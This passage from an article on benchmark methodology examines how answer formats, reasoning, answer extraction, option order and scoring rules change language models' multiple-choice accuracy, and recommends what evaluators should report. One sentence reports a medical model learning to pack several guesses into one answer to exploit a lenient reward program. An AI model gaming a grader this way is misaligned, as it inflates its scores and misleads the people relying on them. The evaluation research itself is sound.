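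The gains for Claude and Qwen on MMLU are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning still changed many of Qwen's answers. Out of 1,140 questions, it corrected 89 wrong answers and made 78 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 11.

The last column comes from a two-stage method. The model first answers without seeing the options, and in a second request it picks the option closest to its answer. Llama gained from reasoning only when it could see the options, and GPT-4.1 mini gained more when it could. Claude and Qwen gained slightly more with the options hidden. The Llama and GPT-4.1 mini results would make sense if reasoning helps mainly by comparing the options, but the Claude and Qwen results don't fit that explanation. A direct test of it would compare reasoning that covers every option with reasoning of the same length that doesn't.

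A model can also reason well and still choose the wrong final answer. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models quantitative and deductive problems as several types of question. The accuracy of the reasoning steps did not necessarily match the accuracy of the final selection.

Newer models often reason internally regardless of the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Instructing them to reply with only a letter did not significantly change any model's accuracy. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8% with a minimal prompt and 98.6% with the letter-only one. Turning off internal reasoning, which was possible only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. A letter-only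 prompt therefore can't be used to measure how accurate these models are without reasoning. The format gap may also be smaller for them, because they can work out the answer before writing it in the requested format.

To isolate the effect of the format, an evaluator should either prevent reasoning in every format or request it in all of them with the same instruction and token limit. A stricter control would save one piece of reasoning per question and have the model answer from it in each format. Any remaining difference could not then come from better or worse reasoning. However, this would test only how the model answers from the reasoning, and would miss any effect the format has on the reasoning itself.

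### Unscored outputs

Some evaluators do not count unscored outputs as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, which hardly affects its results because the extractor found an answer in 99.9% of cases. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, includes them in the total but does not count them as errors of any type, so they lower a model's error rates, though only 4 of the 21 models tested produced unscored outputs.

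When many responses are unreadable, the rule for handling them can determine the score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one task, the extractor could extract an answer from only 2 of 1,000 responses from Google's Gemma-4, and both answers were correct. The benchmark's rule excluded the other 998 responses, which gave a score of 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gave 0.2%.

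A much smaller number of unscored outputs can change which format appears more accurate. Under single selection on MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 963 of 1,140 questions correctly, and 35 of its outputs were unscored. Under isolated scoring, it answered 979 correctly and had no unscored outputs.

| How the 35 outputs count | Single selection (%) | Isolated scoring (%) | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
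| As wrong | 963 / 1,140 = 84.5 | 85.9 | Isolated scoring |
| Left out | 963 / 1,105 = 87.1 | 85.9 | Single selection |

Leaving out those 35 questions assumes that Claude would have done as well on them as on the rest. They may be harder, since Claude may have started working through a difficult problem instead of giving a bare letter. The two formats would tie if 16 of the 35 answers (46%) had been correct, so single selection would come out ahead even if these questions were much harder than average. The difference would still be small enough to be due to chance.

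Claude's measured accuracy rose 2.3 points when it reasoned first, almost entirely because more of its outputs could be scored. Only 6 outputs were unscored with reasoning. Among scored outputs alone, accuracy was 87.1% without reasoning and 87.2% with it.

Some evidence suggests that extraction fails more often on harder questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching extractor failed on 0.1% of responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on ARC-Challenge, 2.6% on MMLU, 16.1% on MMLU-Pro and 25.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are differences between benchmarks, and longer responses may explain part of them. Still, they are a reason not to treat the missing answers as a random sample.

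The format can also cause extraction to fail. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark set a limit of five output tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed and the model scored 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16. Another benchmark stopped each response at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 had finished its reasoning, which lowered its score by 85.9 points. Such settings could easily favour one format over another. Five tokens are enough for one letter but not for a list with explanations, and stopping at the first line break would cut off a ranking with one option per line after its first entry.

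Worked examples also affect the gap because they change with the format. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the share of responses that the original extractor could not read rose from 19.5% without examples to 76% with five. Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model without examples, would have ranked last without the paper's correction to the extractor.

### Different extractors, different scores

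The same responses can give different accuracies depending on how the answers are extracted. In one condition, Hanna and Feng had the models write the text of the chosen option instead of its letter, then matched each response to an option in two ways. A program that compared the wording gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 59.2% and left 219 responses unscored. When Qwen matched the same responses itself in a second request, its accuracy was 73.2%. For Claude, the second method gave an accuracy 3.3 points lower than the first.

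*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared two extractors on 5,700 corrected MMLU questions, averaging results over eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One extractor searched for fixed patterns such as "Answer: C". The other was xFinder, a language model trained to find answers in text. Results are in per cent.

| Prompt | Accuracy, patterns | Accuracy, xFinder | Responses with no matching pattern |
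|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 57.8 | 59.7 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning first | 57.6 | 60.3 | 8.2 |
| Fixed answer format | 57.7 | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| Worked examples | 60.3 | 60.7 | 0.8 |

Reasoning before answering raises measured accuracy by 2.3 points over a fixed answer format when xFinder extracts the answers, but it seems to have no benefit when pattern matching is used instead. The patterns failed to extract answers from many of the longer responses, which cancelled the gain from reasoning.

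xFinder is not fully reliable either. Human annotators read 1,000 of the responses and marked the intended answer or noted that there was none. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, xFinder's larger version agreed with them at 98.4 for the fixed format but only 89.7 when the models reasoned first. The annotators agreed with each other at 97.0 or better for every prompt.

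Most of the disagreements arose because xFinder assigned an answer to a response that had no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. The larger version of xFinder labelled only 1.9% of them as invalid. It also sometimes answered the question itself. With one kind of deliberately ambiguous response, it named an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were correct. An extractor like this can add correct answers that the tested model never gave, especially in the format that produces the most unclear responses.

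Researchers had tried to separate formatting errors from wrong answers before. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, estimated true accuracy as

estimated accuracy = accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong / share of outputs in the right format.

For Claude's single-selection result, the correction gives 0.845 / 0.969 = 0.871, which equals the accuracy among scored outputs. It therefore relies on the same assumption, that the invalid outputs would have been right as often as the others. Even after this correction, ChatGPT was 19 points more accurate when it gave an option's letter than when it gave the option's text. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 58.7% with the letter and 4.2% with the text. But about 30% of the multiple-choice estimates failed the researchers' reliability test, which requires enough outputs in the right format.

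Do and colleagues also had ChatGPT mark its final answer on MMLU in seven ways, such as bold type or double brackets. The corrected accuracies had a standard deviation of about 15 points across these formats. Training on 6,500 examples of the formats reduced this to below 1 point, so most of the variation must have come from how the model handled the formats rather than from what it knew.

An evaluator should check for extraction effects by saving every response and scoring the same text with several extractors. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, and it isolates the extraction step because the model's output does not change. People should also read a sample of responses from each format, including some that the extractor marked as valid.

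*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and responses, does not report accuracy gains where the extractor could read less than 95% of the original outputs, because better extraction could explain part of the gain. That threshold would not have excluded the Claude reversal, since 96.9% of Claude's single-selection outputs were scored. Comparing the format gap with the unscored share is safer, because the missing answers could reverse a gap smaller than that share.

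### Option order

Reordering the options can change a model's answer even though the correct one stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from ARC. The question is "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A when heat was option A, and still answered A when rotating the options put electrical, solar or light there instead. It was therefore right in one order and wrong in the other three.

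The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The test uses every rotation of the list, so each option of a four-option question appears once in each position. A flip is a change in the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, so answering A every time counts as a flip because A stands for a different option in each rotation.

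Another measure shows whether accuracy depends on where the correct answer is. For each position *j*, let *R*ⱼ be the share of questions the model gets right when the gold answer is there. This is the recall for that position. The spread is the standard deviation over the *K* positions,

spread = √([(*R*₁ − *R̄*)² + … + (*R*_K − *R̄*)²] / *K*),

where *R̄* is their average. For example, recalls of 66%, 60%, 58% and 52% have a spread of 5 points.

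The next table gives both measures for the models that Hanna and Feng tested on MMLU. They also ran 100 of the questions four times in the same order to see how often the answer changed without reordering. Flip rates and changes are in per cent, and spreads are in percentage points.

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate over four orders | Changed over four identical runs | Recall spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
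| GPT-4.1 mini | Letter only | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reasoning first | 13 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Letter only | 23 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning first | 21 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Letter only | 31 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 34 | 21 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Letter only | 55 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning first | 53 | 27 | 0.8 |

With the letter-only prompt, the answer changed on 20% to 55% of the questions when the options were reordered, far more than when the same prompt was simply run again. With reasoning, many of the answer changes may come from ordinary variation between runs. This variation occurred even at temperature zero, probably because hosted models are not perfectly repeatable and a small early difference can alter the rest of a long response.

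Llama's flip rate barely changed when it reasoned, but its recall spread fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. Its answers still depended on the option order, but they no longer favoured certain positions overall. A model can therefore have a low recall spread even when many of its answers change with the option order.

Option order can create a format gap even when both prompts use the same order. A model may favour option A when it gives one letter, but tend to copy the printed sequence when it writes a list. If the benchmark puts the correct answer more often in a position the model favours in one format, that format will gain an advantage. Ok and colleagues show that the accuracies in two of the tested orders differ by at most the flip rate. The difference is usually much smaller because gains and losses partly cancel, but it can be large when all the correct answers are in one position. Across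 their tests with at least three options per question, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

### Why removing order effects may not raise accuracy

Suppose a model can only guess at a four-option question and always chooses the option labeled A. If the options are rotated so that the correct answer appears once under each letter, the model is right in one of the four orders, for an accuracy of 25%. Now suppose a new format makes it choose one option at random and keep choosing it in every order, whatever its letter. The model's answer is now stable, but it is right in either all four orders or none, so its expected accuracy is still 25%.

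Ok and colleagues found the same thing in real models. One correction first estimates the model's overall preference for each letter, then divides the letter probabilities by those estimates. This reduced the average gap between positions from 16.7 to 9.6 points but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Another method shows the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the highest product. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order.

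A format can also remove order effects by withholding useful information from the model. In one version of the two-stage method, the model answered without seeing the options, and a program matched its answer to the options by wording. The match did not depend on option order, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy on MMLU was only 37% to 47%. Isolated scoring may lose accuracy for a similar reason.

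When a model did the matching instead, the two-stage method reduced GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by 7.6 points without a clear change in accuracy. Part of that reduction came from the test design, because Hanna and Feng kept the first answer fixed and repeated only the matching step for each option order.

An evaluator can control for order by testing every rotation of the options in every format and averaging the accuracy. A single random shuffle for each question would prevent a systematic advantage for one position, but it wouldn't measure how much the order matters.

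### A design that separates the causes

A controlled experiment would use the same questions in every condition and vary answer format, reasoning and option order independently. For four-option questions, it would need the following requests.

| Format | Orders | Reasoning | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single selection | 4 | Off and on | 8 |
| Ranking | 4 | Off and on | 8 |
| Joint scoring | 4 | Off and on | 8 |
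| Isolated scoring | None, but 4 separate options | Off and on | 8 |

That is 32 requests per question, or 36,480 for a set of 1,140. The evaluator should choose the tie rule in advance, save all responses and apply the same extractors to every format. Repeating some conditions would show how much the answers vary between identical runs.

The effect of ranking is then the difference in accuracy between ranking and choosing, averaged over the four orders, at the same level of reasoning:

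effect(reasoning) = accuracy(ranking, reasoning) − accuracy(choosing, reasoning).

Suppose the accuracies are as follows.

| Reasoning | Choosing (%) | Ranking (%) | Effect of ranking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| On | 82 | 81 | −1 |

In this invented case, ranking lowers accuracy whether or not the model reasons, but much less when it does. An evaluator who compared choosing without reasoning to ranking with reasoning would see a gain of 6 points and wrongly conclude that ranking helps.

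Smaller question sets also make the measured gap less certain. GPT-4.1 mini switched between right and wrong on 200 of 1,140 questions when the format changed from single selection to isolated scoring. At that rate, the 95% margin for a difference in accuracy is about 2.4 points either way with the options in a single order. On all 14,079 MMLU test questions, it would be about 0.7 points. In Ku's example, one small model's accuracy on 77 questions rose from 53.2% with a minimal prompt to 70.1% with a letter-only prompt, and the difference across the prompts tested was statistically significant. On 1,037 questions, the same two prompts gave 63.2% and 62.7%.

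## What format effects mean for benchmark results

A model's accuracy on MMLU can support three claims: that the model knows a certain amount, that it is better than another model, or that it will do well in practical use. The answer format affects each claim differently. The underlying issue is construct validity, or whether a score measures what people claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. About 40% used multiple choice for at least some questions.

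Format effects most directly weaken the claim that a benchmark score measures how much a model knows. Llama-3-70B was 77.3% accurate on MMLU when it chose, 73.9% when it scored and 72.1% when it ranked. The model and the questions were the same, so these figures can't all be the share of the material it knows. The chance correction that Hoyt and colleagues proposed assumes that a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer. It puts the share of answers known at 70% for choosing and 63% for ranking, which widens the gap from 5 points to 7. The highest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate. An awkward format can make a model appear to know less than it does, but a list of options can also help it find an answer that it couldn't have produced unaided.

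The best format for testing a model's practical use is the one in which people will use it. A program that picks a software tool from a list does something like single selection, and a search engine does something like ranking. In those cases the format effect is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Most uses of language models resemble neither task. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that only about 7% of requests in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something. By contrast, multiple-choice tasks made up 32% to 79% of three prominent test suites.

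High scores in any format can also be a poor guide to practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its combined benchmark index. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models simple questions in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across a family. Much of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

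### How the format changes a lead

Whether a format effect changes a comparison depends on how much the effect differs between the models. If ranking cost every model five points, every lead would stay the same. In general, for models A and B,

lead when ranking = lead when choosing + effect on A − effect on B.

In the MMLU test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o led Qwen1.5-72B by 0.1 points under single selection, which is one question out of 1,140. Ranking raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 5.8, so the lead grew to 11.5 points. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other models was behind GPT-4o.

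| Model | Single selection | Ranking | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 1.6 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

The five models stayed in the same order under the ranking format. Four of them lost similar amounts of accuracy, so the gaps between them changed by at most 1 point. Their losses from scoring varied more, and Qwen1.5-72B fell from first to last among the middle three.

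The original order of those three models was already uncertain. Under single selection, Qwen1.5-72B led Qwen1.5-110B by 17 questions. By McNemar's test, that lead is significant only if there were no more than 75 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In that case, at least 222 of the 251 questions that Qwen1.5-72B missed would also be among the 268 that Qwen1.5-110B missed, which is a lot of overlap. Llama-3-70B's lead of about 39 questions over Qwen1.5-72B under scoring is more likely to be real, because it remains significant with up to 395 questions on which the two models differ.

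GPT-4o's narrow lead under single selection is also doubtful because its score there looks too low. If its real accuracy was between 83% and 87%, it led Qwen1.5-72B by 5 to 9 points, and the format changed the lead much less than it appears to in the table.

### Gaps between current models

Developers of the leading indexes have largely stopped using multiple choice to compare the best models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its main index. It described the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Version 5.0 of the index has nine tests, none of them multiple choice, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests.

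Some recent multiple-choice results show small gaps between models. In Freyer and colleagues' October 2026 MedQA test, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Liquid d1 and Jev were within 0.8 points of one another, or about 10 questions. The generative models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were 2.7 points apart. Zhao and colleagues measured changes of 3 to 8 points on MMLU, which are larger than either gap.

But those changes come from models released by May 2024, and the effect may be smaller today. When Wang, Ma and Liu had newer models reason first and then give every answer a probability, accuracy changed by −1.3 to +1.8 points. In the extreme case, one model would lose 1.3 points and its rival would gain 1.8, changing the lead by 3.1 points, enough to reverse either gap on MedQA. But models near 100% have little room to gain. Current format effects could plausibly reverse a lead of less than a point, but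 there is little evidence that they would reverse one of three points or more.

### Keep, repair or replace multiple choice

The main argument for keeping single selection as a fixed standard is that it is inexpensive, objective and easy to repeat. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, want to move away from multiple choice, but they concede that it reliably measures how well models do on multiple-choice tests. They also suggest reporting it alongside free answers because it is harder to game. An evaluator who runs every model through the same program can track progress over time even if the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

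Evaluators have not all tested models in the same way. Epoch AI measured 55% accuracy on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a claimed accuracy of 65%. It put the difference down to test settings, which organisations often don't publish. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes to the options or to how the answer was read could move a model by up to eight places in the ranking.

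If one organisation ran all the tests with published settings, the results would be repeatable, but the settings might still favour some models. In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when they used rare symbols as labels or scored each option without showing the others. Mistral-7B never moved by more than two places.

Balepur and colleagues would limit multiple choice to testing comprehension and checking objective facts, which they think it suits, and they want better questions and scoring methods that discourage guessing. They also recommend item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Unlike a simple count of correct answers, this method can distinguish a question that only the best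 model answers correctly, which is probably hard, from one that only the worst model answers correctly, which is probably faulty or has a faulty answer key.

*BenchMarker* (2026) supports the focus on better-written questions. Ten models were less accurate on questions that broke two or more writing rules, and more accurate on questions that had leaked into public sources. Each comparison is between different groups of questions, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

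Attempts to repair a benchmark can also fail. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. On MMLU it scored 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%.

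These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models normally rely on them. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. *BenchMarker* also found that such shortcuts had no consistent effect on accuracy. Repairing questions cannot remove every format effect, because a model can choose one option and rank another first even when the question is perfectly written.

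Chandak and colleagues would remove the options altogether. The model answers freely, and a second model checks whether the response matches the gold answer. To compare grading methods, they used Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The table shows how well each method agreed with a rule-based check of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers to hard mathematics problems. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

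| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option's text, options not shown | 0.07 |
| Single selection | 0.26 |
| Separate true/false judgement of each option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Small Qwen3 model matching answers to the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching answers to the gold answer | 0.98 |

Accuracy was about 50% with separate true/false judgements and 52% with answer matching. But the model was often right on different questions under the two methods (π = 0.43).

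On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent models used for answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The ranking of the 17 tested models also changed when they answered freely. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer responses when given options.

The comparison assumes that correct free answers are the right target, so a test of choosing was bound to agree with them less well. A π of 0.26 is a serious flaw if the goal is to measure whether a model can produce answers, but not if the goal is to measure whether it can recognise them. The method also needs questions that make sense without options and have only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions for this reason, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics.

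They did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving the checker vague or multiple answers. This is a risk. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a medical model on short answers, and it learned to put several guesses in one response when the reward program accepted them.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored ARC-Challenge by comparing the likelihoods of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. This change also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30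 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

This is a good reason to distrust older sensitivity figures based on likelihoods. But Hua and colleagues did not ask for rankings or scores, so their result does not account for the gap between choosing and ranking. Some sensitivity also remained. For the same four models on GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions under all 12 prompts, and the answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52% of the questions.

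When a question has one clear answer, checking a model's free-form answer against a reference answer seems a better way to measure what the model can produce than multiple choice. Artificial Analysis already does this in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions in its main index. Multiple choice still makes sense for decision models, which can only choose among supplied options. The company's separate index for these models includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and a test of whether decisions stay the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

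### Partial knowledge

Under single selection, a wrong answer earns nothing, even if the model had narrowed the choice to two options. Balepur and colleagues describe three scoring methods from education that take account of partial knowledge. In probability scoring, the test-taker gives a confidence for every option. Negative marking subtracts points for wrong answers but lets the test-taker leave a question blank. In elimination scoring, the test-taker removes wrong options and stops when unsure.

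When a model answers a four-option question by elimination, one fair scoring rule gives a point for each wrong option removed and subtracts three for removing the correct answer. Removing one option at random earns nothing on average, because 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. In the question about Australia's capital, a model that removed Perth and Melbourne and then stopped would earn two of the three possible points.

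Negative marking discourages only blind guessing. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, guessing among four options earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. If a model can rule out two of the options, guessing between the other two earns 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 on average, so a model with partial knowledge should still answer.

A ranked list also contains evidence of partial knowledge, although it does not show where the model became unsure. If a model knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and ordered the four options at random on the rest, its hit rate at *N* would be *k* + (1 − *k*) × *N*/4. Correcting for guessing should then give the same *k* at *N* = 1, 2 and 3. The next table shows the corrected MMLU results in per cent.

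| Model | Estimated *k* at 1 | Estimated *k* at 2 | Estimated *k* at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 63 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 63 | 71 | 66 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 62 | 72 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 84 | 88 |

The estimate rises by 6 to 13 points from the first column to the second for every model, so the models must have partial knowledge on some questions rather than either knowing the answer or guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo gains the most, perhaps because a weaker model can have partial knowledge on more questions. The figures at 3 are weaker evidence because their sampling margins are 4 to 6 points either way.

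Hit rates at 2 and 3 should supplement first-place accuracy, not replace it. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo shrinks from 21.6 points at 1 to 11.2 at 2 and 5.3 at 3. Both models' hit rates are approaching 100%, which leaves less room for a difference, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that the models are nearly equal.

### Why ranks and ratings are not evenly spaced

A ranked list does not show how far apart the options are, so any average of the positions has to assume a spacing. Suppose model X ranks the gold answer second on both of two questions, while model Y ranks it first on one and fourth on the other. X looks better by average position (2 against 2.5), but Y looks better by mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.50). The two measures disagree because average position treats every step as equal, while reciprocal rank makes the step from second to first worth six times the step from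 fourth to third.

Reporting the hit rates avoids this choice. If one model has a higher hit rate at every *N*, it will have the better average under any spacing that gives fewer points to lower places. GPT-4o leads the other four models at *N* = 1, 2 and 3 in both ranking and scoring, so its first place does not depend on the spacing. When both rank the options, Qwen1.5-72B leads Llama-3-70B by 0.1 points at *N* = 1, but Llama leads by 0.1 at *N* = 2 and 1.5 at *N* = 3, so which of them ranks better depends on how much the lower places count.

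The same problem affects a judge's ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose one system receives ratings of 3 and 4, and another receives 1 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if a 5 means an outstanding response and the other levels are close together, the true values of the five ratings might be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The averages would then be 2.5 and 5, and the second system would be better.

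Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that averaging ratings as if they were evenly spaced can reverse the apparent effects, and that more data cannot fix the error. They recommend a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the spacing from the ratings. For two neighbouring ratings, *k* − 1 and *k*, it gives

log[P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = ability − difficulty − severity − τₖ.

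Ability is a property of the tested model, difficulty of the prompt, and severity of the judge. The threshold τₖ measures how hard it is to move up to rating *k*, and the thresholds can be unevenly spaced. For example, if τ₄ is 0.5 and τ₅ is 2.5, a model needs two more units of ability to have even odds between 4 and 5 than between 3 and 4.

Katoch and colleagues combined this model with one for pairwise verdicts and applied both to MT-Bench. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about 10% of the pairs of systems changed order. The combined model also corrected for judge biases, such as GPT-4's preference for models from its own family, so this figure does not isolate the effect of spacing. The combined model also assumes that one number can describe a language model's ability on every task, which is doubtful for a benchmark with varied prompts.

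### What a report should include

Readers can judge a format effect only if they know how the evaluator produced the scores. Bean and colleagues recommend testing how format requirements affect performance, checking the accuracy of automatic answer extraction, and reporting the uncertainty of every main score. Only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates and the pattern it uses to extract multiple-choice answers, so even an organisation that runs many tests can practically share this much detail.

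A report that compares answer formats should include:

- **Prompt:** the full text for each format, including the worked examples, any instruction to reason, the token limit and the temperature.
- **Format:** what the model had to write, how the options were ordered, and which part of the response counted as its answer. For scoring, this includes the scale and whether the model saw the options together.
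- **Tie rule:** the rule itself, the number of ties, and how many included the gold answer, since extreme tie rules can move accuracy by almost 20 points.
- **Unscored outputs:** the number in each format, how they counted, and the accuracy without them.
- **Paired uncertainty:** the number of questions that were right in only one format, in each direction. A comparison of two models needs the same counts.

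If *b* questions were right only under the first condition and *c* only under the second, out of *n*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Its approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose only model A is right on 100 of 1,140 questions, and only model B is right on another 80. A leads by 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If the report gave only two accuracies near 80%, a reader who treated them as independent would calculate a margin of 3.3 points. The paired counts give a more precise estimate and require no extra data, because the evaluator already has the individual results.
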